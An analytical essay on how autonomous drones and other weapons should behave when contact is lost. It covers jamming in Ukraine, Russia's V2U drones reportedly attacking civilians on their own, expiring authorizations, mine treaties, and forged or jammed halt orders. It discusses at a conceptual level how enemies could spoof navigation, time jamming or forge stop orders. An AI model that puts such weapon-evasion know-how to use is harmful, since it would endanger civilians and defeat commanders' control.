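The most disputed case is the RQ-170, a secret American surveillance drone that came down largely intact in Iran in December 2011. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an Iranian engineer said that Iranian specialists first cut the drone's communication links and then fed it false satellite navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while its instruments showed it at its home base in Afghanistan.

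American officials blamed a malfunction. The law professor Jack Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted the engineer's claim that Iran had hijacked the drone and quoted an official who called it "ludicrous". Experts interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) accepted that the drone had known weaknesses but doubted that its lost-link routine would land it automatically at its real base, which the engineer's account requires.

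Smaller navigation errors of this kind do happen. Air & Space Magazine's *The Drone that Stalked Bin Laden* reports that during a 2008 exercise in Arizona, surrounded by active jamming equipment, a GPS-guided supply pallet dropped by parachute crashed into the car that was there to collect it. The hijacking remains unproven. If it did happen, the return routine helped the enemy, because anyone who can falsify the location of home can capture a drone that flies there on its own.

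### What should silence mean?

Suppose an army sends 100 drones to attack vehicles on a road, and an enemy jammer cuts off 70 of them. The attack should continue if the vehicles turn out to be tanks, but the commander orders a halt if they turn out to be carrying refugees.

| Default | The vehicles are tanks | The vehicles are refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means stop | 30 drones attack, 70 make a false halt | All 100 stop |
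| Silence means continue | All 100 attack | 30 stop, 70 keep attacking |

An enemy can disarm a force by jamming it if the force's drones are set to stop when they lose contact, but if they are set to continue, nobody can recall the ones that have lost contact. The enemy also influences how many drones lose contact. It has good reason to invest in jammers when jamming stops the drones, so an army that sets its drones to stop will face more jamming.

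The sensible choice also changes with time. Suppose that in each minute there is a 1% chance that something happens on the road that would make the commander call off the attack. The probability that the attack should have stopped after t minutes of silence is

p = 1 − 0.99ᵗ,

which is 2% after two minutes and 26% after thirty. In the earlier example of the possible refugee column, the officer should have stopped the drones at a probability of 2%. Drones with the same stakes could therefore justifiably continue for about two minutes without contact. If a wrongful attack were only nine times as bad as a needless stop, instead of 49 times, the threshold would be 10% and the limit about ten minutes. This is an argument for permission that lapses after a set time.

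### How jamming has changed drones in Ukraine

Both armies in the war in Ukraine have faced this choice, because each jams the other's drones heavily. In December 2025, about 28% of the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launched hit something, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Jamming caused only some of the losses, since Ukraine also shoots many of these drones down.

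One way to avoid jamming is to control a weapon through a fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it, as some Spike missiles do. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Russia's share has reached 60% in some important sectors, according to Euromaidan Press's *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*.

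Controlling a drone through a cable is the best available way to keep the ability to halt it, because the operator can see its video and abort the attack until impact. But the cable adds weight that could otherwise go to explosives or batteries, and it is far too short for drones that fly hundreds of kilometres.

The alternative is to let the drone finish by itself. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian report on jamming and AI drones, describes how Ukrainian pilots still fly their drones by hand most of the way, while software recognises objects and steers the last stretch. The quadcopters Ukraine used against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their course after losing the radio signal, and early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target without a link, according to Just Security.

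Russia does this on a large scale with the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that originally cost about $300. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, the operator locks on to a target and the software follows it in the camera image. If the link fails, the drone continues its attack. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025.

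The software tracks contrast and movement and does not identify what it is following. If the operator locks on to a truck and then sees children climb out of it, the defender's own jamming will block the abort command, and nothing on board can replace the operator's judgment.

Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has fitted some of its long-range Geran drones, its version of the Shahed, with stored map images. The drones compare these images with the ground below, so they depend less on satellite navigation. By December 2026 Kyiv had one jamming system against satellite-guided Shaheds and another against radio-controlled ones. After attacks on 2 December that killed at least nine people, the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that, as a result of the jamming, autonomous drones were now striking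 the capital practically "at random" (UNITED24 Media, *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*).

Image-based navigation does not have to make a weapon fail-deadly, however, because a drone that can reach Kyiv without satellites could use the same method to fly home.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U is a small attack drone designed to work without a link to an operator. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and has a range of roughly 40 to 60 kilometres. Software on a commercial Nvidia computer on board searches for vehicles, buildings and people. Early examples also let an operator take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile phone network, according to UNITED24 Media.

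The V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had a modem, but those it recovered in October and November did not, CSIS reports. Without a modem, a V2U has no signal for Ukraine to jam, but Russia also has no way to halt it once it is in the air.

In May 2025 a group of seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled above them and attacked. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also records attacks on groups of people, including at markets. CSIS treats the May attack as evidence that the drones selected targets themselves. This is plausible, but an operator may have been involved, because drones recovered in the following weeks still had modems.

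The Institute for the Study of War found that drones with AI generally still need at least some communication and an operator to identify targets. But Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia now has several designs that can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

### Nuclear forces that hear nothing

Nuclear planners had to decide how forces should respond to lost contact long before drone designers did. Each new British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The commander's checks reportedly include listening for BBC radio. The prime minister's options are said to be telling the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgment,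 or to join an allied navy. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

By most accounts, once the leadership has switched on the Soviet Union's Perimetr system (often spelled Perimeter) in a crisis, its sensors monitor for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, tremors and radiation. The system also checks whether the links to the high command still work. If the sensors detect explosions and the links are dead, launch authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can launch special rockets that fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

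In both cases, an attack requires more than silence. A British commander looks for other evidence that the country has been destroyed, and Perimetr needs both prior activation and signs of explosions. When contact is lost, the decision passes to surviving people close to the weapons. A V2U without a modem has no such person to decide, and it attacks whether or not anything has happened to its commanders.

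Armies could copy part of this by passing authority to the officer at the local control station, under instructions written in advance, when a drone unit loses contact with headquarters. That would not help if the link between the control station and the drone failed. A drone with 15 minutes of battery also lacks the days that a submarine commander can spend working out what the silence means.

### Defaults that depend on the situation

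A drone does not need the same default for its whole flight. The rules could depend on its mission, where it is and how far the attack has progressed. An army might adopt something like this:

| Situation when the link fails | Default |
|---|---|
| Flying out, no target approved | Return to base |
| Searching for targets | Choose none, wait two minutes, then return |
| Attacking an approved radar station in open country | Finish, if the camera image still matches the stored one |
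| Chasing an approved truck | Finish if impact is seconds away, otherwise break off |
| Over a town | Disarm the warhead and fly to a crash site chosen beforehand |
| Defending a ship against missiles | Keep firing at incoming missiles |

The principle is that a weapon that has lost contact may carry out a decision a person has already made, if that decision is unlikely to be out of date, but may not start a new attack. Missile defence is again the exception, partly because it is unlikely to mistake civilians for incoming missiles.

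Some aircraft already vary their default response to lost contact in a simpler way. A U.S. Air Force accident report describes a Reaper that lost its uplink three seconds after touching down. It entered a separate routine for a fast-moving aircraft on a runway instead of climbing away on its emergency mission.

Compared with a single rule for every loss of contact, this would prevent the worst attacks on bystanders and leave the enemy less to gain from jamming, but it has several weaknesses.

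The drone has to be able to detect which situation it is in. The jamming that cuts its link will often disrupt satellite navigation too, and a drone that miscalculates its position by two kilometres may apply the rule for open country while flying over a town. When its position is uncertain, it should use the more restrictive rule, but an enemy can then trigger that rule by jamming navigation.

Rules can also conflict, for example when a truck approved as a target drives into a town. Someone must decide in advance which rule prevails and test that decision. Four phases of flight, three kinds of area and three kinds of target already make 36 combinations. The 2017 Reaper flew the wrong route even though its crew had only one stored route to keep up to date.

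The use of a fixed target can change after an attack on it is approved. A barracks, unlike a radar station, can become a shelter or a school without looking any different to a camera. If the intelligence behind the approval is wrong or out of date, a drone that has lost its link cannot receive a correction. The rule for finishing an attack without contact should therefore cover only targets whose military use is obvious from the outside, or attacks that will end within minutes.

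An enemy who learns the rules will also adapt to them. If drones finish approved attacks but start no new ones, the best time to jam them is before anyone has approved a target. If the drones disarm over towns, the enemy has a reason to park its launchers in towns, although using civilians as a shield is a war crime.

Defaults are mostly software settings, and a unit that keeps losing drones to jamming will want to change "return" to "continue". Russia removed the modem from its V2U drone within months. An army that wants to keep its defaults in place through a hard campaign could require someone outside the unit to approve any change, and record each drone's setting at takeoff.

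## Authorization that expires unless renewed

An expiring authorization permits a weapon to use force for a fixed time and lapses unless someone renews it. A commander can therefore stop a weapon that has lost contact by not renewing its authorization. Jamming can block a renewal and halt the weapon against the commander's wishes, but it cannot keep the weapon fighting after the authorization expires.

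An expiry clock runs even while the radio link works, unlike a lost-link timer, which starts only when contact drops. The clock therefore also stops a weapon whose operators have died or forgotten about it.

### From train brakes to file servers

On many trains the driver has to keep a pedal or handle pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. This dead-man control usually works when a driver collapses, but in January 2003 a driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs apparently held the pedal down. The train took a bend too fast and derailed, killing him and six other people. On many trains the driver must now also press a button at intervals.

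An expiring authorization can fail if the operator renews it without thinking. An operator who renewed permission for each of 100 drones every five minutes would have to send a renewal every three seconds. The operator would soon want a program to do it, and the permission would then last for as long as the program kept running. It is more realistic to renew permission for a whole unit at once, after looking at what it has attacked since the last renewal.

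Computer scientists call this kind of permission a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines it as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over a thing only until a deadline. Gray and Cheriton wanted workstations to keep copies of files from a central server without using out-of-date versions. A workstation gets a lease on a file for, say, 10 seconds. If someone wants to change the file during that time, the server first asks the workstation for approval. If the workstation has crashed and does not answer, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change.

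The server can therefore determine when the workstation's rights have ended, even if it cannot reach the workstation. Similarly, if a headquarters gives a drone permission to attack for 30 minutes, it can conclude after 30 minutes that the drone has stopped attacking, and can send an ambulance down the road. A headquarters that has been out of action and has lost its records can reach the same conclusion by waiting as long as the longest permission it ever grants.

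Gray and Cheriton also describe a server that extends many leases with one broadcast and ends a lease by leaving it out of the next broadcast. A commander could renew a whole brigade's authorization this way and stop one unit by leaving it out.

With 10-second leases, the server's total workload was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. But the calculation assumed that failures were rare, and military links fail much more often. When a lease expires, the workstation only has to check with the server again, but a force whose permission to attack expires could lose a battle.

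### How long permission should last

Suppose permission lasts for T minutes and the control station renews it every r minutes. Each renewal restarts the countdown, so a weapon that loses contact stops at most T minutes after its last renewal.

The worst time for the link to fail is just before a renewal is due, when only T − r minutes of permission remain. Suppose interruptions last m minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, which means that an interruption is equally likely to end in any given minute, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it outlasts the permission is then

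e^(−(T − r)/m).

A halt is false if the attack should have continued. The table assumes that authorization is renewed every 5 minutes, interruptions last 10 minutes on average, and the force attacks every 10 seconds.

| Permission lasts | Most attacks after the last renewal | Chance of a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 | 61% |
| 15 minutes | 90 | 37% |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 8% |
| 60 minutes | 360 | 0.4% |

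For interruptions that begin at random moments, the chance falls to about 48% with a 10-minute permission and 6% with a 30-minute one. Renewing every minute also reduces the worst-case chance from 61% to 41%, but every transmission gives the enemy another opportunity to locate the control station.

In the earlier example of the refugees on the road, the stakes would justify letting drones continue for only about two minutes without contact. If permission lasted two minutes and the control station renewed it every minute, it would lapse in about 90% of the interruptions that began just before a renewal was due. No choice of T solves this, so the army would need a better link, such as a fibre-optic cable, or would have to accept that the drones will often stop.

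### Clock errors and jamming

The more dangerous clock errors are a slow clock on the weapon, which keeps it attacking after headquarters believes it has stopped, and a fast clock at headquarters, which sends the ambulance too early. The opposite errors make the weapon stop early or the ambulance wait longer than necessary. In Gray and Cheriton's paper, stopping early only adds some messages, but in combat it is a false halt.

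Ordinary clock drift hardly matters. A quartz clock with an error of 100 parts per million drifts by about a fifth of a second in 30 minutes and about four minutes in 30 days. A false time signal is a greater danger. If a drone takes the time from satellite navigation, an enemy could end its permission early by spoofing the signal, and a faulty signal could prolong it.

The control station can send a duration instead of an end time, so that the drone counts down on its own clock and the two clocks don't have to agree. But if a relay then delivers a renewal five minutes late, the permission also ends five minutes late, so headquarters has to allow for slow delivery. The timer should be separate from the targeting software so that a fault in the software doesn't also disable the timer, just as a rocket's termination system is separate from its guidance. A simple circuit could cut power to the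 weapon's firing mechanism when the time runs out.

The formula greatly underestimates the risk of false halts under deliberate jamming, because a jammer does not switch off at random. An enemy who knows T and can keep jamming for that long will cause a false halt every time. If the enemy can also detect the renewals and starts jamming just before one is due, T − r minutes are enough. Increasing T from 10 minutes to 30 raises the jamming time needed from 5 minutes to 25, which gives the army more time to find and destroy the jammer.

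### Treaties on mines and torpedoes

Some weapons have had a legal duty to expire for more than a century. The *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), also known as Hague Convention VIII, came into force on 26 January 1910. It prohibits:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them
- anchored contact mines that remain dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings
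- torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target

Only the rule for unanchored mines sets a time limit. Anchored mines may stay live for years, although states promise to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time".

The convention applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a Naval War College article, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which can react to a ship's magnetism or noise without touching it. The article still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

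For land mines, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996) sets numerical limits. This is Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It has been in force since December 1998, and the United Nations lists 107 parties. The limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to those that soldiers lay outside fenced and guarded areas:

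- **After 30 days:** no more than 10% of activated mines may have failed to self-destruct.
- **After 120 days:** no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine.

To meet the 120-day limit, each mine needs a back-up called self-deactivation, in which an essential part such as the battery runs out permanently. If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most 1% of mines, which leaves one mine in a thousand active (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). Self-deactivation is the purer form of expiry because a battery runs down even if nothing else in the mine works, while self-destruction requires a working timer and charge.

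States could postpone these limits on older mines for up to nine years. The rules are weaker for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines.

### How well the timers worked in Kuwait

The best field evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War. US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Pentagon put the mines' self-destruct reliability at 99.99%, which implies about 12 failures, but a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 failed mines.

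The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable because the contractor had reported 746 failed anti-tank mines of one type, although US forces had fired only 432 mines of that type. The objection is fair, but excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231 failed mines, about a hundred times the number expected for the whole war. A Pentagon official who visited the clearance work also considered its records accurate.

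The Pentagon tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and none was still live afterwards. That supports the 99.99% figure under test conditions. But the Army's 1998 field manual stated that 2 to 5% of scattered mines fail to self-destruct as intended, and GAO found that sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces make the mines less reliable.

If the contractor's count is right, at least 1.7% of the mines failed to self-destruct. That is far worse than the Pentagon's specification but could still satisfy the protocol's 10% limit. It is harder to judge whether the mines would have met the 120-day limit, because a mine with a dead battery may no longer work as a mine. Clearance workers reported that what they took to be failed mines exploded for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, and they suspected the desert heat was the cause.

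American procedures allow for errors in the timers. The mines self-destruct after 80 to 100% of the set time, so a 4-hour mine may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes. Disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching mines with a 15-day timer.

These margins protect only people who know when the timer started. One Army report stated that the Air Force had flown more than 35 missions to drop Gator mines, a scatterable type, without reporting or recording them. Ground units then unknowingly entered the minefields. An army that relies on expiring permissions for drones would need to tell everyone who might enter the area when those permissions expire.

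### Mine policy since 2020

The first Trump administration allowed the US military to use mines with timers of up to 30 days. Good Morning America reported in 2020 that the Pentagon estimated a 6 in a million chance that such a mine would stay active too long. The dispute over Kuwait is a good reason to doubt that the rate is that low outside a test range.

The Biden administration restricted mines again in 2022, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed this on 2 December 2025. The Department of War's interim policy (2025) has no geographic limits but requires all activated mines to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up that deactivates them. This is stricter than the protocol, which allows mines without timers in fenced and guarded areas. However, the policy sets no maximum failure rate. It also encourages the services to buy systems that troops can switch on remotely when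 a threat appears and off when it passes. The Army had asked for such a switch in reports after the Gulf War.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits even anti-personnel mines that self-destruct. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, and that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines. Finland and Poland have since left too, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five countries are still bound by the protocol, so mines they lay outside guarded areas must expire.

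Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls this the highest total since 2020.

### Drones, sea mines and sentry guns

A 30-minute authorization limit has no effect on a small drone with a 15-minute battery, so the limit has to be shorter than the flight time. Expiry matters more for drones that stay in the air for hours. Even a drone with no radio, such as later versions of Russia's V2U, could carry a fixed timer, although nobody could renew its authorization after launch.

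Some automated systems leave weapons behind. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army is testing an autonomous version of its Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. If the vehicle's authorization expires, it stops laying mines, but those already on the ground stay active until their own timers run out. If 1.7% of the 960 mines failed to self-destruct, about 16 would remain.

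Authorization for sea mines is hard to renew because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. A fixed life of days or months is more practical, and a navy that needs the minefield for longer can lay new mines. Ships must still treat the old minefield as dangerous until someone has checked it, because a few timers will have failed.

An automated sentry gun may have mains power and could keep firing for years, but it stays in one place, so a buried cable can carry the renewals. The protocol's rule for mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees is a possible model. Soldiers may place these mines outside a fenced area for at most 72 hours, and only if the unit stays close by and keeps civilians out. An army could similarly require a guard to check the area in front of the gun at each change of shift before renewing the gun's permission to fire.

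The right to renew can expire as well. A unit commander might be able to renew the drones' permission every few minutes, but only for a day unless headquarters extends that right. A commander who ignores an order to stop could then keep the drones attacking for a day at most. The War Powers Resolution sets a similar 60-day limit for a president.

### Limits on area, ammunition and attacks

A time limit does not control how much a weapon does before its permission expires. Other limits can cover some of the gaps.

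| Limit | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A working clock | A fast weapon does great harm before the time is up |
| Area | Accurate navigation | The weapon attacks the wrong people inside the area, or spoofing moves the boundary |
| Ammunition | How much the crew loads | The weapon runs out during a genuine attack |
| Number of attacks | A reliable counter | The enemy uses up the limit with cheap decoys |

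Limiting ammunition is the most dependable method because it needs no electronics. It suits a drone on a planned strike better than it suits a gun that may have to defend a base against an attack of unknown size.

Time limits and attack limits work well together. The circuit breaker described earlier, which trips after 12 attacks, stops a force that attacks every 10 seconds long before a 30-minute permission expires. A force that attacks only once an hour would take about half a day to trip the breaker, so the time limit stops it much sooner.

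### What a weapon should do at expiry

When permission runs out, a drone should normally stop choosing targets but keep flying and navigating. It needs enough fuel left to return, so when planners set T, the length of the permission, they must consider how far away the drone will be. A warning a few minutes before expiry would give the drone time to climb or move to where it can regain contact.

If a renewal arrives a minute late, it seems reasonable to let the operator reactivate the drone after checking that the situation has not changed. After a longer gap, someone with restart authority should decide whether to reactivate it. Accepting every late renewal automatically would be a mistake, because the drone could resume an attack that people on the ground believed was over.

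A mine can be designed either to explode or to go dead when its authorization expires. A mine that explodes leaves no live charge to clear but may injure someone nearby. A dead mine looks the same as a live one, so people still have to avoid it or pay experts to remove it.

### Could the enemy simply wait?

An enemy who knows that a minefield expires after four hours can wait and then cross it. This is sometimes acceptable, because armies often lay mines to delay an attack, and four hours may be all the defenders need.

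Waiting for a weapon's permission to expire is less useful to an enemy if the permission can be renewed, because the enemy also has to block the renewals or destroy the office that sends them. Varying the length of the permission, T, unpredictably between 20 and 40 minutes would make it harder for the enemy to know when the weapon has stopped. But an enemy who can jam the renewals for 40 minutes doesn't need to know the exact time, because the permission will have expired by then.

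The objection to expiring authorization is strongest for defensive weapons, because an enemy could jam the renewal signal to a base's air defences until their permission to fire expired, and then attack. Soldiers at the base should therefore be able to renew permission by cable or by hand, and permission to shoot at incoming missiles could last much longer than permission to attack targets on the ground.

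A strike on headquarters could have the same effect on a whole force. Several separate offices could share the right to renew, so that the force keeps working if one is destroyed. But then one office can't stop the force by declining to renew, because any other office can keep it fighting. If each of three offices independently renews by mistake 5% of the time, the chance that at least one keeps the force going is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). An explicit halt order should therefore cancel any remaining permission and block further renewals until someone with restart authority lifts it.

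## Forged and jammed stop orders

An order that overrides every other permission is also useful to an enemy. Someone who can forge it can disarm a force just before attacking it. Someone who can block it can keep drones killing civilians after their own commander has tried to stop them, perhaps to embarrass the government that sent them. An outsider can attack a halt order in four ways:

| Attack | What the enemy does | Usual result |
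|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Sends a new order that looks genuine | False halt |
| Replay | Records a genuine order and sends it again later | False halt |
| Blocking | Jams or cuts the halt channel | Failed halt, or a false halt if silence means stop |
| Deception | Tricks the official into issuing or withholding an order | Either |

### Operation Corona

In 1943 German controllers guided night fighters to British bombers by voice radio. A pilot had little more than the frequency and the controller's voice to show that an instruction was real, and Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) took advantage of this. Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret*, a short history of the operation, describes the procedure:

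1. Listeners at Kingsdown in Kent noted the frequency as soon as a German controller came on the air.
2. The transmitter station at Rugby had less than two minutes to tune to it.
3. Rugby sent a weak signal so that a checking station could confirm the frequency.
4. Rugby switched to high power, and German speakers at Kingsdown gave the pilots false instructions.

The RAF first used Corona during a raid on Kassel on the night of 22 October 1943. Its speakers, some of them refugees from Nazi Germany, impersonated German controllers and sent fighters to the wrong place or told them to land at once, which amounted to a forged recall. The real controller reportedly lost his temper and swore, and his British impersonator told the pilots that the Englishman was now swearing.

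The RAF still lost 43 of the 569 bombers it sent to Kassel, a high rate even for that year. According to British accounts, false instructions made most of the night fighters land early during a raid on Ludwigshafen on 17 November, when the RAF lost one of 83 bombers. But the RAF was also jamming radios and radars and sending decoy raids, so nobody can separate Corona's effect from the rest, and Rugby Radio Station says the number of aircrew it saved will never be known.

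The Germans replaced their male controllers with women, and the RAF responded with German-speaking women. A voice is weak proof of identity because the other side can copy it.

### Surrender by video

A fabricated video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms appeared on 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Hackers also put the message on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). The American television station KHOU found that versions of the video drew hundreds of thousands of views. However, nobody reported a unit that stopped fighting because of it.

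The fake Zelensky video was poorly made, with the head in the wrong place and a voice that was clearly not his. Ukrainians were also expecting it. CyberScoop's *Zelenskyy deepfake crude, but still might be a harbinger of dangers ahead* reports that the government had warned of a fake surrender video on 2 March, and that soldiers had warned each other the same day. Zelensky was also able to reply quickly. The researcher John Scott-Railton told Fortune (2022) not to assume that such fakes "will always be so badly executed".

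Another country could copy the warning and the quick denial, but the forgery's poor quality was luck. The denial also depended on the president having working communications.

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread more fake videos, in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender. The videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The view count does not show that any soldier believed them.

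On 28 February 2026, as American and Israeli strikes on Iran began, hackers used BadeSaba, a prayer app that people already trusted, to send its users the message "Help has arrived!" and then tell soldiers to lay down their weapons in return for amnesty. Olejnik (2026), in *Information warfare in Iran*, reports that the messages arrived over half an hour and that the app had 37 million installs. Gerut (2026), in *Cyber retaliation from Iran is a problem for U.S. companies*, gives more than 5 million downloads. Nobody claimed responsibility, but the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*, thought it was most likely a government operation.

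There are no reports of Iranian soldiers obeying the message. But the hackers sent it through the real app, so they did not have to imitate one. If an enemy takes over the station that sends halt orders, the enemy's orders will likewise pass any check the weapons make.

### Deceiving commanders

In June 2025, Israel reportedly sent a fake message summoning Iran's top military leaders to an underground bunker. Israeli jets then bombed the bunker, killing 20 people. This account comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which spoke to ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials about the wider campaign.

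The message was a forged order to meet, but it may have had the effect of a halt. An Israeli commentator quoted in The JC (2025) said it left nobody to order an opening salvo of 1,000 missiles. These accounts come from the Israeli side, which has an interest in making its spies look formidable. The news agency JNS, citing The New York Times, reports that the commander of Iran's missile forces and his staff ignored an order not to gather and died at an emergency meeting. Both accounts could be true if the fake message prompted the meeting.

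An enemy who wants to trick an officer into ordering a halt has to invent a reason for one. In the earlier example, the officer should stop her drones if there is even a 2% chance that refugees are on the road. That low threshold protects civilians, but it also makes her easy to fool, because a fake video of refugees only has to be slightly believable.

Armies already struggle with false footage. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) describes an officer who used AI-altered videos to claim advances that never happened. Russian sources have posted such videos in large numbers since June 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The commander was deceiving his own superiors, but an enemy could try the same thing with faked footage of refugees.

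### Forged stop signals on railways

Railways provide some of the clearest evidence of what a forged stop order can do, because drivers and trains must respond to one immediately. Reuters reported that unauthorised radio signals stopped 25 Polish trains in four regions in one day in August 2023. The signal had no protection against imitation, and hobbyists had discussed it online for years. "Everybody could do this," said the researcher Lukasz Olejnik, quoted in Paganini's *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*.

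Trains using Poland's newer digital radio also brake if they lose contact with it, which gives attackers a different way to stop them. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* quotes a warning that blocking one of the radio's control centres would stop far more trains than forging a signal on the old system, because a forged signal reaches only nearby trains. Centralising a halt channel can therefore make a single attack more damaging.

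Someone forged an alarm on Taiwan's high-speed railway at 11.23 p.m. on 5 April 2026, even though the railway used protected radios. The company said that three trains stopped and normal service resumed 20 minutes later (Shan, 2026, *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail*). The Next Web reports four trains and 48 minutes of disruption, and says nobody had changed the system's cryptographic keys for 19 years. A friend reportedly gave the suspect, a 23-year-old student, some of the settings he needed (heise online, *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system*).

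The controllers stopped the trains before investigating. When they contacted the sender, he contradicted himself and broke off contact. The company then confirmed that it still had all its handheld radios, which showed that the alarm had come from an outsider.

### What codes, numbers and clocks prevent

Authentication checks who sent a message. In a simple version, the control station and the weapon share a secret key. The station combines the key with the order to calculate a short tag, which it sends with the order. The weapon repeats the calculation and obeys only if its result matches the tag. If the tag is 64 bits long, an enemy who makes a thousand guesses a second for a year has about 1 chance in 600 million of finding a valid one.

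Authentication does not prevent a replay, because a recording of a genuine order includes its authentication tag. Sequence numbers help because each order carries a higher number than the last, and a weapon rejects any order numbered at or below the highest it has accepted.

Suppose headquarters sends halt order 41 to a group of drones, and one drone behind a ridge misses it. The enemy records the order and plays it to that drone the next day. The drone's last order was number 40, so it accepts number 41 and stops. A time stamp prevents this if the drone rejects any order more than, say, a minute old. The authentication tag has to cover the number and the time as well as the order, or the enemy could change them.

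The order should also name the unit it is for, as in the messages that the US test ranges proposed after the Global Hawk crash, and the tag should cover that name so that an enemy cannot replay one unit's order to another. Restart orders need the same checks, since a replayed restart order could undo a halt.

Authentication does not defeat jamming, because a weapon can check only the messages that reach it. It also does not protect against a deceived commander. If a fake video convinces an officer that refugees are on the road, she sends a stop order with the right key, a new sequence number and the correct time, and the drones should accept it because the order is genuine.

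### Why halt orders are hard to protect

A weapon can ignore a launch order that it cannot verify, and no attack follows. If it ignores a halt order that it cannot verify, it keeps attacking, but if it obeys every such order, anyone with a transmitter can stop it.

Halt orders also have to work when people make mistakes or equipment fails. An officer in a hurry may mistype a code. If a missile destroys the main control station, the backup may not have the number of the last order, so weapons could reject its first message as a replay. One solution is to reserve a block of much higher numbers for the backup. A drone whose clock has reset after a power failure may reject a genuine order because the timestamp doesn't match its clock.

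If 500 drones share one secret key, an enemy who captures one and extracts the key can forge orders to all the others. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage but means sending 500 separately coded orders.

A digital signature avoids this. Headquarters signs the order with a private key, and each drone holds a public key that can check signatures but not make them. The drawback is that signatures are long. Over a link of 160 bits per second, the rate in Frankel's missile proposal, a 64-bit tag takes 0.4 seconds to send, while a common 512-bit signature takes 3.2 seconds. Signatures that resist quantum computers are usually longer still. The shortest signature in one US standard, ML-DSA, is 2,420 bytes long and would take two minutes to send. Most military links are much faster than this, but heavy jamming can slow them down.

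Wrongly rejected orders matter more in a large force. Suppose a drone accepts a genuine halt order 99% of the time. In a force of 500, an average of five drones will keep fighting, and the chance that every drone stops is below 1%. A second check that wrongly rejects another 1% raises the average to about ten. Resending the order helps if noise caused the rejection, but a drone with an out-of-date key will reject every copy.

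### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Helps most against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second channel | Blocking | The enemy may need to forge only the weaker channel |
| Short pause pending confirmation | Forgery and deception | The enemy can time the pause to suit an attack |
| Challenge and reply | Forgery and replay | It needs a working link in both directions |
| Local physical control | Blocking | Somebody has to be near the weapon |

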